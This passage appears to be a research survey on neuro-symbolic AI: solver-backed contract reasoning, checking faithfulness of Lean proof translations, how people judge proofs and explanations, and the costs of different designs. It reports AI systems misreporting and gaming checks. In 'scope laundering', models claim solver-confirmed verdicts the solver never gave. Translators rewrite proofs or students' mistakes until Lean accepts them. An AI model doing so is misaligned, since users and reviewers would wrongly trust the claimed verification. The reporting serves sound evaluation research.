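A model can also report a verdict that the solver never returned. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Know Your Limits*, which tested five models on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. The task was to decide whether a clause entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Each model translated the clause and the statement into first-order logic. The researchers then ran Z3 on the translation to get one verdict, and got a second by prompting the model to classify the pair by running the solver.

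The table gives the percentage accuracy of both verdicts and of a direct answer without formulas. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%.

| Model | Direct answer | Model's verdict on the formulas | Z3's verdict | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
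| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Every model's own verdicts were more accurate than Z3's. Part of the gap comes from unusable code, which counts as a wrong answer. Without it, Z3's accuracy with GPT-OSS would be about 64%, nearly the same as the model's own, but with Qwen it would still be only 57%.

The figures for Claude are harder to interpret because Z3's error rate was 25.5%, but the paper's breakdown of wrong verdicts adds up to only 12%, and it lists no unusable code. If code failures account for the difference, Z3 was right in about 86% of the cases where it returned a verdict. That is slightly better than Claude's 83%, so Claude's lead over the solver may not be real.

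Wang and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for cases where the model reports "entailment" or "contradiction" as if it had run the Z3 solver, but Z3 returns "neutral" for the same formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding the invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. These verdicts may still be correct, because a model may have understood the contract but left something out of the formulas. But a lawyer who believes that a solver has confirmed a verdict may check it less carefully than if she knew it was a model's opinion.

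This problem is fairly easy to prevent. The program around the model can run the solver and copy the verdict from its output, as Logic-LM does. The model can still describe the reasons incorrectly, but it can no longer invent the verdict.

The reverse error was much less common. In 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, Z3 correctly found an entailment or contradiction that the model missed, usually because the model overlooked a constraint in the formulas.

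### Premises that lawyers leave unstated

The contracts came from ContractNLI, a dataset whose labels reflect how people interpret contracts. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by the stricter standard of logical entailment. Of the 109 labels that changed, 71 went from "entailment" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradiction" to "neutral".

One clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. To conclude that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement, one must also assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Many readers would accept the conclusion, and a lawyer would probably take that assumption for granted, but a solver can't derive the conclusion unless the assumption is included as a premise.

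People don't always agree on whether a premise is missing. Two annotators gave the same label in 81% of cases, and most of their disagreements were over whether a statement was entailed or neutral. "Neutral" may therefore be logically right but of little use to a lawyer, because the right legal answer may be "entailed" even when there is no proof.

It would be more useful to explain that the statement follows if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Wang and colleagues propose having a solver find the smallest set of extra premises that would change the verdict, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. The lawyer would then answer one specific question instead of reviewing a whole translation. Wang and colleagues haven't tested this yet.

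### Which proof did Lean check?

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down by developing a singularity in finite time. Its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a written paper and a formal proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but not without controversy.

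The Lean proof establishes the theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, raise a different question, which is whether Lean also checked the argument in the written paper. They begin with a small example, the claim that this polynomial is never negative when x is at least −1:

```
p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

Written proof:   p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²    wrong
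Lean proof:      p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)    right
```

According to the written proof, both factors are non-negative, so their product must be too. But the factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. One of the factors, x − 1, is also negative whenever x is less than 1. The theorem is still true, because in the correct factorisation (x − 1)² is never negative and x + 1 is non-negative when x ≥ −1.

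The researchers gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who treated that acceptance as a check of the written proof would have wrongly concluded that the written proof was correct. In a second example, the written proof was correct, but the model still replaced it with a different correct argument.

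The Lean code can depart from the written reasoning because nothing checks that the two match. The model revises the code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. If the written argument is wrong, the model can only succeed by departing from it.

### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the written paper concerns a smooth function F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. N is the rate of change in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹F is the function with average zero whose rate of change in that direction is F. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be:

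```
Paper:  ‖N⁻¹F‖ up to order m  ≤  constant × ‖F‖ up to order m + 4
Lean:   ‖N⁻¹F‖ up to order m  ≤  constant × ‖F‖ up to order m + 5
```

Here "‖F‖ up to order r" means the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to the r-th. With m = 0, the paper's bound on the size of N⁻¹F uses F and its first four derivatives, while the Lean bound also uses the fifth. The paper's bound implies the Lean bound, because including more derivatives can't make the largest value smaller, but the Lean bound doesn't imply the paper's.

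Both proofs add up an infinite series over pairs of whole numbers, but the terms shrink with the third power of the distance from zero in the paper and with the fourth power in Lean. Both series have a finite sum, but the faster decrease requires an extra derivative.

A second mismatch is in a bound on the pressure. The paper's bound involves one quantity, while the Lean version also involves another and has a substantially different proof. Neither version clearly implies the other.

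The written paper may still be correct despite these mismatches, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim either way. The sharper bound with four derivatives may well be true, and the paper gives a short argument for it. The theorem doesn't need that bound, because the Lean proof succeeds without it. But a mathematician who wants to use the bound elsewhere can't rely on Lean to have checked it.

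GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in about three minutes. The prompts named the passage and mentioned a concern that the translation was unfaithful, so these results don't show how well the model would search a whole paper or how many false alarms it would raise. The researchers also checked both examples by hand, which they called highly time-consuming.

A model could instead write the paper from the finished Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would still have to check this translation. That is true, but the paper would at least start from the argument that Lean had verified, which seems better than writing the proof and the paper separately.

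Some mismatches are much worse than an extra derivative. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations. The project's paper reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books. A member of the Lean community who examined them wrote that he could not find one without a fatal error. The project had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems.

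### Does the impossibility result matter in practice?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can always translate mathematics faithfully. In their example, a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which some polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement only makes sense if *n* exists.

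Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. It has a solution for every *n* (x = n, y = 0), so there is no smallest *n* without one, and r is undefined. But the Lean library function for "the smallest number with this property" returns 0 when no number has the property. The translation therefore gives r a value that it lacks in the original. Lean sets n = 0 and r = 1, and accepts the statement because 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

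The problem is easy to spot in this equation, but no program can decide for every polynomial equation whether such an *n* exists, even if given a solution to the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). So no system can recognise every case in which a definition like this one fails.

This result has little bearing on most everyday uses, because it concerns a translator that has to succeed on every possible input, including definitions that no mathematician could settle either. The halting problem is also unsolvable in general, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. A translator could state "if such an *n* exists" as an explicit condition instead of deciding the question. A missing 24-hour condition in an airline's contract has nothing to do with undecidability, and a careful reader can find it.

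### Letting people check the system's reading

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built *LeanSide*, a system that shows students how it has interpreted their proofs. Students in an undergraduate linear algebra course type a proof in ordinary language or upload a photo of one. Language models split it into small steps and translate each step into Lean. A separate model call then translates the Lean back into English. LeanSide displays this translation beside the student's own step, in green if Lean has verified the step and with an error message if not. This last call receives the Lean code and error messages but not the student's proof, so the model can't just repeat what the student wrote.

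The researchers observed 23 students, none of whom could write a proof in Lean, as they wrote and revised 137 proofs. Experts judged every step and found that LeanSide had misrepresented 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (19%, which the paper gives as 18%). The system was therefore less faithful when students had made a mistake and most needed accurate feedback.

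The cause was often the same as with the cubic polynomial. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for example, the sizes no longer matched and the statement would not compile in Lean. The model had instructions to preserve mistakes, but it also revised its code until it compiled, so it added the transpose. Small corrections like this accounted for 12 of the unfaithful steps.

Students noticed most of these changes. Their judgments agreed with the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones. In 11 revisions, students found their own mistake because LeanSide's version of a step differed from theirs. But they paid more attention to steps with error messages than to green ones, and in three cases they missed a misreading and wasted a revision. LeanSide now requires students to confirm every interpretation before they submit an assignment, though many leave this until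 the end.

The error messages were harder to use. Experts judged that 63% of the messages about individual steps explained the mistake as a person would, compared with 3 of the 13 messages about why a proof was incomplete. Lean's errors often concerned small details that the students didn't expect to have to prove. Hints about what to do next did better, at 11 out of 13. The hints came from a library of intermediate results that took considerable work to prepare and was matched to the course's grading rubric. Much of what made the feedback readable therefore came from the course rather than from Lean.

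About 60% of the revisions made progress, while nearly 30% were unhelpful or led students in the wrong direction. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether students did better than they would have with an ordinary chatbot or a textbook. Most participants were computer science students who had volunteered for extra credit.

Doubtful students became more confident after they had checked that each step matched what they meant, not as soon as they saw that Lean had verified the whole proof. This is a good reason to show users how the system interpreted their steps. The Lean code was much less useful. Twenty of the 23 students said reading it gave them no additional information they needed, although they thought it useful to know that the code existed. The other three learned something from the comments in the code. One found that a step was true only because both sides of the equation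 were zero, not for the reason the student had in mind.

### Do proofs help people understand?

Some of the best evidence on how people read symbolic proofs comes from research on description logics, the family of logics behind OWL. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues ran four studies comparing ways to present such proofs (*In the Head of the Beholder*). A typical proof starts from three premises: every A has an r, every r that an A has is both a B and a C, and nothing is both a B and a C. It concludes that there can be no As. One version shows the steps as a tree, and another as running text.

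In the first study, 16 students familiar with logic rated short proofs as easier than long ones. The researchers had expected experienced participants to do better with trees and less experienced ones with text, but found no such difference.

The third study is the most informative. It had 173 participants and compared proofs shown as trees with proofs shown as text, each in a static version and an interactive one that let readers reveal the proof step by step. The statements used invented words so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants tended to rank trees above text, but none of the formats led to better answers about the proofs, so people's preferences were a poor guide to what they understood.

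This null result is only weak evidence that presentation doesn't matter, because the questions were too hard for most participants. The average score was 2.36 out of 12, so there was little room for scores to be lower in one format than in another. The fourth study used easier proofs with 108 participants. They averaged 2.30 out of 6, and a test of general reasoning ability no longer predicted their scores, so the researchers didn't compare the formats.

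People who work with these logics don't agree on what makes a proof easy either. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews with ten regular users, who gave varying answers when asked whether a long proof with simple steps is easier to understand than a short one with intricate steps.

Alrabbaa and colleagues left for future work the more basic question of whether a proof helps more than a list of the premises it uses. They expect this comparison to show a larger effect than any they tested. The list may be enough for Ana, since the step from it to the refund is obvious. A proof should help more when each premise looks reasonable but their combined effect is surprising, as in the example about As.

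### Do explanations help people spot wrong answers?

A person can understand an explanation and still accept a wrong answer because of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with written explanations instead of symbolic ones. They showed high-school graduates answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that the graduates could follow but mostly not solve. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

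Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it. The table shows the percentage of right and wrong answers each group accepted. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
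|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Full reasoning | 76.0 | 55.2 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

People who saw an argument for the answer accepted more right answers than the group with no explanation, but also more wrong ones. Only arguments on both sides lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by more than about a percentage point. The effects on wrong answers are small, though. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of six percentage points is about six judgments and could easily be due to chance.

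Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for full reasoning and 40.9% for arguments on both sides. They suggest that people who saw only an answer had too little information to judge it. Full reasoning also led to as many correct judgments as arguments on both sides, so it seems to have helped somewhat.

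If arguments against an answer do help people, solvers may have an advantage because they can produce counterexamples, which are specific reasons to doubt a conclusion. But if the model has left out the 24-hour condition, the solver will give Ana a proof that she is due a refund, and no counterexample.

Showing people evidence may change their attitudes more than their behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in an AI system's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on its answers and their confidence did not change significantly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which explanations increased reliance on AI advice without improving the resulting decisions. In other experiments it cites, access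 to sources sometimes helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could also raise trust when the support was weak.

In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), 14 students used ChatGPT with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Seven trusted ChatGPT's responses and seven didn't. Two of those who trusted it gave the good reason that they could check its suggestions with Dafny. But even with access to a real checker, the students' trust did not always match how well they had done.

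None of these experiments tested whether a solver's proof helps people reject wrong answers. An informative test would include valid proofs based on faulty translations, since a proof is most likely to mislead there. One group could see the proof, another the premises, and a third the premises next to the sentences they came from.

### What the law asks for

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system listed in the Act, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

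The article doesn't require a proof or an account of the network's internal computation. If a bank used a solver to apply its lending rules, the premises behind a refusal could supply many of the main elements. To explain the system's role, the bank would probably also have to say that a language model extracted some of those premises from the applicant's documents. The applicant could then check whether the model misread a payslip.

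Under the Act, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for the listed high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but it would delay the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and the right depends on those rules.

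## Which design explains better, and what does it cost?

Direct comparisons of the two designs are rare. Chen (2025) knew of no earlier one, so he or she built a system of each kind for *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*. Chen concluded that the separate design is more promising because people can follow its reasoning more easily and it keeps its language model's abilities.

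### A network made of logic gates

Chen's integrated system, the Logic Neural Network, consists entirely of logic gates. Each gate takes two yes/no inputs and returns yes or no. The inputs have four possible combinations, and a gate can return either answer for each, so there are 16 possible gates, including "and", "or" and "exactly one of the two".

Training needs something it can adjust gradually, so each neuron starts out as a formula with four weights:

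```
c = σ(w1·a + w2·b + w3·a·b + w4)
```

Here *a* and *b* are the outputs of two neurons in the previous layer, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Without the product a·b, no choice of weights could represent "exactly one of the two".

After training, a program feeds the four combinations of inputs into the formula, rounds each result (anything above 0.5 becomes 1) and looks up the gate that gives those outputs. Suppose training has set w1 and w2 to 2, w3 to 1 and w4 to −3:

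| a | b | Formula | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | σ(−3) = 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | σ(−1) = 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | σ(−1) = 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | σ(2) = 0.88 | 1 |

Only the last line gives 1, so this neuron becomes an "and" gate. Training determines the gates, but the connections between them are random and fixed from the start. Chen lists this as a weakness because the connections may not suit the argument the network needs.

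A single neuron of this kind learned each of the 16 gates, taking 64 training steps on average, compared with 163 for an earlier type of gate network. Chen then tried whole networks on two classification tasks. On 286 breast cancer records, the new network was right 78.6% of the time, the earlier gate network 76.1% and an ordinary neural network 75.3%. On 48,842 census records, all three scored about 85%. The new network's 3.3-point lead over the ordinary one on the cancer data is small, because it would amount to fewer than ten patients even if the test had included every record.

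### A pipeline for general questions

Chen's separate system, LLM-SS, answers yes/no questions such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. It works in three stages:

1. Llama 2 7B writes down relevant premises, each a plain statement or an if-then sentence.
2. CodeQwen1.5-7B, a model for writing code, translates them into Clingo's language. At each token, a program blocks every continuation that the grammar forbids. If only "True" or "False" may follow an equals sign, the model can't write anything else there.
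3. Clingo derives the answer.

For example, "If Sam owns more than five cows, then he is rich" becomes:

```
rich(sam) :- no_of_cows_owned(sam, Number), Number > 5.
```

Chen tested the system on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives percentages.

| System | Language model | Right answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Llama 2 7B | 60.6 | 0.6 |
| LLM-SS | Llama 2 7B and CodeQwen1.5-7B | 54.5 | 1.5 |
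| LLM-SS without the grammar constraint | Llama 2 7B | 48.5 | 17.8 |
| Faithful Chain-of-Thought | GPT-4 | 54.0 | Not reported |

Chen credits the grammar constraint with cutting the failures from 17.8% to 1.5%. Some of the drop may be due to CodeQwen, because the version without the constraint used Llama 2 for the translation as well. The extra answers were poor. Of the questions each version answered, it got about 59% right without the constraint and 55% with it. Guessing would get about half of these questions right.

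The pipeline scored six points lower than plain chain of thought, which Chen attributes to errors of meaning in the translation. For example, one premise might give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", which Clingo can't compare. Such errors probably explain a large part of the gap. But some of it may come from chains of thought that reach the right answer from premises that don't support it, which is the flaw Chen set out to fix.

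### How far does Chen's conclusion reach?

The two systems never ran on the same task because, Chen explains, gate networks can't yet process ordinary text and LLM-SS isn't suited to tables of patient data. The comparison therefore uses three criteria: whether a system reasons symbolically, whether people can follow its reasoning, and whether it keeps the abilities of a language model. LLM-SS meets all three, while the gate network meets the first, partly meets the second and fails the third.

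Chen points out that the cancer network has 640 gates, too many for a reader to follow an argument through, even though anyone can look up what a single gate does. This is a fair objection to the network, but it has more to do with size than with design. A Clingo derivation with 640 steps would be just as hard to follow, and the StrategyQA questions needed only a few premises.

The gate network fails the third criterion because it never contained a language model. Chen argues that the result holds for integrated systems in general, since they all embed gates or rules in a network. But LoGiPT, Calanzone and colleagues' version of Llama 2, and the models trained with LogicReward are integrated systems that are still language models. The study doesn't compare a separate design with a tuned language model, and the models it uses date from 2023 and 2024.

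The conclusion about explanations may still be right for tuned models, but for a different reason. A gate network has too many rules to read, whereas a tuned model has no explicit rules at run time, so there is no trace to read.

### The case for keeping the solver separate

If people can inspect the formulas, they can find out why an answer is wrong. Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*. They ran Qwen3-4B on a laptop and had it translate ordering problems, such as working out who finished second in a race, into facts and constraints. The model also had to cite the words that each constraint was based on. A program checked the citations and repaired common mistakes, and a solver then found the order.

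When the translation was complete and every constraint had support in the text, 99.1% of the answers were right; otherwise, none were. So a person who finds a fault in the translation has very likely found the cause of the wrong answer. However, Ramírez and Alvarez judged completeness against reference constraints, which an ordinary user would not have.

Separate parts are also easy to replace. *SymbolLKG* (2026) describes a system that sends each problem to whichever of Z3, Prover9 and Pyke suits it best. Canoğlu and Qara could rerun pipelines such as Logic-LM with language models from 2026 without training anything. The rules are easy to change too. If Ana's airline changes its limit from 24 hours to 48, somebody edits one number.

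The strongest argument is that a solver can enforce rules that training only encourages. In *Complex Reasoning over Vision and Language*, Kordjamshidi (2026) reports that logical knowledge in training can help a model with unfamiliar problems, but recommends explicit reasoning at run time where safety matters. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) also warn that trained networks may not follow their rules.

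In Chen's test, though, every answer that Clingo derived followed from its premises, and 44% of the questions still got a wrong answer.

### The case for building the reasoning in

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* comes closest to a fair comparison of the designs, because it tests SPRING and Logic-LM with the same language models on the same problems. SPRING uses Z3 only in training, to reward steps that are valid and new. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-8B. In the knights-and-knaves puzzles, each character either always tells the truth or always lies.

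| Method | Logic-grid puzzles | Law-school questions | Knights and knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without further training | 50.4 | 33.5 | 49.6 |
| Logic-LM | 22.9 | 26.0 | 8.6 |
| Training on final answers alone | 70.9 | 67.3 | 77.1 |
| SPRING | 77.9 | 73.9 | 93.1 |

SPRING beat Logic-LM by 55 points on the logic-grid puzzles. But Logic-LM also did worse than the same model without a solver, which suggests that Qwen3-8B is bad at writing the formulas. It had not been trained to write them, whereas SPRING's version was trained on 250 puzzles from the same collection. Training on final answers, without a solver, accounts for 48 of the 55 points. A fairer comparison would use a pipeline whose translator had similar training.

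SPRING's accuracy also drops when the search gets large. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it solved 91.5% of the small grid puzzles but only 20.4% of the largest.

Its models write a formal version of each step next to the English so that a user can check it, but these steps don't determine the answer. In the grid puzzles that the 4B model got wrong, Z3 could read 99% of the formal steps, and 99% of those were valid given the model's own version of the clues, so a user who checked each step would have found almost nothing wrong.

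Another argument for integration is that a tuned model can cope with vague text because it doesn't depend on a translation at run time. In He and Wang's tests on EntailmentBank, which covers reasoning from everyday scientific facts, GPT-4o scored 81.8% with chain of thought but only 27.4% when it translated the problems into Prolog. The second score probably understates how well translation can work, because the prompt contained no sample program. On logic-grid puzzles, adding a sample program raised GPT-4o's score with Prolog from 28.9% to 58.8%.

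GPT-4o had no special training in logic for this test, so the result favours ordinary language models in general. It doesn't show that tuning with a solver makes them better at handling vague text.

### The case for a general model with tools

A developer can also skip both designs and use a general model with the option of running code. Such a model can solve many of the older puzzles without that option. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 98.5–100% of 200 sampled logic-grid puzzles without tools. They also solved 97–98% of a sample from SATBench, where Sun and Meel needed special training and a solver to get a 9-billion-parameter model to 97.2%. The general models are likely to be much larger, so the small one may still be cheaper to run.

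Tools matter more on harder problems. In *MathConstraint* (2026), access to Python raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 18.5% to 70.5% on problems that require a search through many combinations. Reasoning and tool calls can partly substitute for each other.

*HyperLogic* has its own harder test of 100 long problems in Chinese. Without tools, none of seven models got more than 16% right. When they could run code, they scored between 20.7% and 55.7%, but most rarely used a solver. For five of the seven, 78–89% of the attempts with saved code were plain Python, which commonly listed candidate answers and filtered them with handwritten rules. Adding a library that connects to solvers helped five models and hurt two, and the best score rose only to 57.0%. Newer models may do better.

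When the same seven models worked on an easier set of problems without tools, 50–64% of each model's mistakes came from missing possibilities or including impossible ones, and 12–26% came from misreading rules. So it makes sense to have a program search for the possibilities.

These Python programs are useful as explanations because people can read their rules, change a fact and run them again. But if no candidate passes the filter, the program reports only that nothing was left, whereas a solver can return an unsatisfiable core, a set of rules that can't all hold together. That would help someone who wants to know which clauses of a contract conflict. On the hard problems built around minimal sets of conflicting rules, accuracy with a code sandbox was 15.3%, the lowest for any problem type. Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter makes a system neuro-symbolic in the same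 sense as a solver does.

Letting the model choose also makes explanations less predictable. Ana might get a program with today's answer and only a chain of thought with tomorrow's. If training rewards only correct answers, the program may contain none of the reasoning behind the answer, as was true of many of Mellgren and colleagues' programs.

### Computing time

The solver takes very little time. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), Z3 took a median of 7 milliseconds per problem, while the three language models took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per call. The *SymbolLKG* pipeline averaged 122 seconds per logic problem, and language model calls took over 99% of that time. So the running time of a separate design depends mainly on the number and length of its model calls.

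Ramírez and Alvarez compare this cost with that of asking a model several times and taking a vote:

```
voting:           (number of answers × cost of one answer) + counting the votes
separate design:  translating + checking + solving + repairing
```

They measured both with Qwen3-4B on 120 ordering problems.

| Method | Right answers | Model calls | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 31.7% | 1 | 259 | 3.6 |
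| Vote over five chains of thought | 28.3% | 5 | 619 | 16.5 |
| Translation and solver | 27.5% | 1 | 703 | 11.6 |
| Translation and solver, with checks and repair | 93.3% | 1 | 703 | 11.3 |

With checks and repair, the separate design was far more accurate than voting and took less time. But each direct answer or chain of thought could use at most 128 tokens, while a translation could use up to 1,280. Because 128 tokens is very little for reasoning about seven objects, the other methods would probably have scored higher and taken longer with a higher limit.

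The advantage also depends on the task and the model. On problems with rules about groups ("all data tasks come before all model tasks"), Qwen's direct answers required fewer resources and were slightly more accurate, at 85.0% against 81.7%. Phi-4-mini-reasoning produced few usable translations of the same problems, and its accuracy fell from 18.3% to 4.2%.

An integrated design moves much of the computation into training. SPRING's 4B model took about 45 minutes for each pass through its training data on four H200 graphics processors, or less than 19 hours for the maximum of 25 passes. Sun and Meel's 9B model took around 24 hours. Developers train the model once, and then again whenever they change the rules or the underlying model. In return, a question may need only one model call. The reward for new deductions also shortened the average solution to a grid puzzle from 35 steps to 22.

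### Writing the rules, and questions that don't fit them

The effort of writing rules is harder to measure. Chen describes one separate system whose builders exhaustively listed family relationships by hand, and another, AlphaGeometry, for which people translated the geometry problems. Some integrated systems also require this kind of work. Logic Tensor Networks, for example, need their rules before training starts. LLM-SS avoids the work by having a language model supply the premises, but no expert has approved them.

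Formalisations written by experts can also be wrong. *HyperLogic* cites an audit of FOLIO, the expert-written dataset behind many of the results on solvers, which found that 42.5% of the dataset's formalisations were incorrect. Correcting the labels changed measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points, so a lead of a few points on FOLIO means little. For their own problems, Zhang, Peng and colleagues had two models write formal versions separately and a human expert resolve the discrepancies. Few companies would do this for every customer's question, though an airline could do it once for its contract.

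Neuro-symbolic systems also require engineering work. Kordjamshidi considers the lack of shared software libraries a major reason why few people build them, and Belle and Marcus mention the added complexity. A general model with a code sandbox avoids most of this work.

Some questions are hard to state formally, however much effort goes into the rules. He and Wang found three common obstacles: unstated rules, sentences with complicated clauses, and claims about what is possible or necessary. Benchmark scores can hide this problem. Ramírez and Alvarez kept only the problems that their formal language could express, so their 93.3% doesn't measure how often it could express a real question.

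### Which design suits which task?

None of these comparisons measured whether readers understood or judged the answers better. In the table, "evidence" therefore means evidence about accuracy, cost or broken rules, and every claim about better explanations counts as argument.

| Kind of task | Suitable design | What the choice rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Short, clearly stated questions where only the answer matters | General model without tools | Evidence: nearly perfect scores on older puzzles in *HyperLogic* |
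| Clearly stated problems with a very large search | General model with code tools, or a separate solver | Evidence that tools help, from *MathConstraint* and *HyperLogic*. Argument for preferring a solver, which can add proofs and cores |
| One narrow kind of puzzle, many times over, on a small model | Integrated, or a small model trained to call a solver | Evidence: SPRING and SAT-RL, mostly on puzzles like those in their training |
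| Decisions under written rules that people may dispute, such as refunds | Separate, with rules that experts have checked | Argument for the explanations. Some evidence on accuracy, from Sadowski and Chudziak |
| Rules that a system must never break, such as drug warnings | Separate, or a solver that checks the model's answer | Evidence that tuned models still break rules. Argument that the check is worth its cost |
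| Rules that change often | Separate | Argument: editing a rule is easier than training again |
| Loosely worded text that relies on common knowledge | Language model without a solver at run time | Evidence that translation fails, from He and Wang's older models. Argument that tuning with rules would help |
| Judgements that no rule settles, such as telling apart illnesses with the same symptoms | Language model with sample cases | Evidence: one test by Sadowski and Chudziak |
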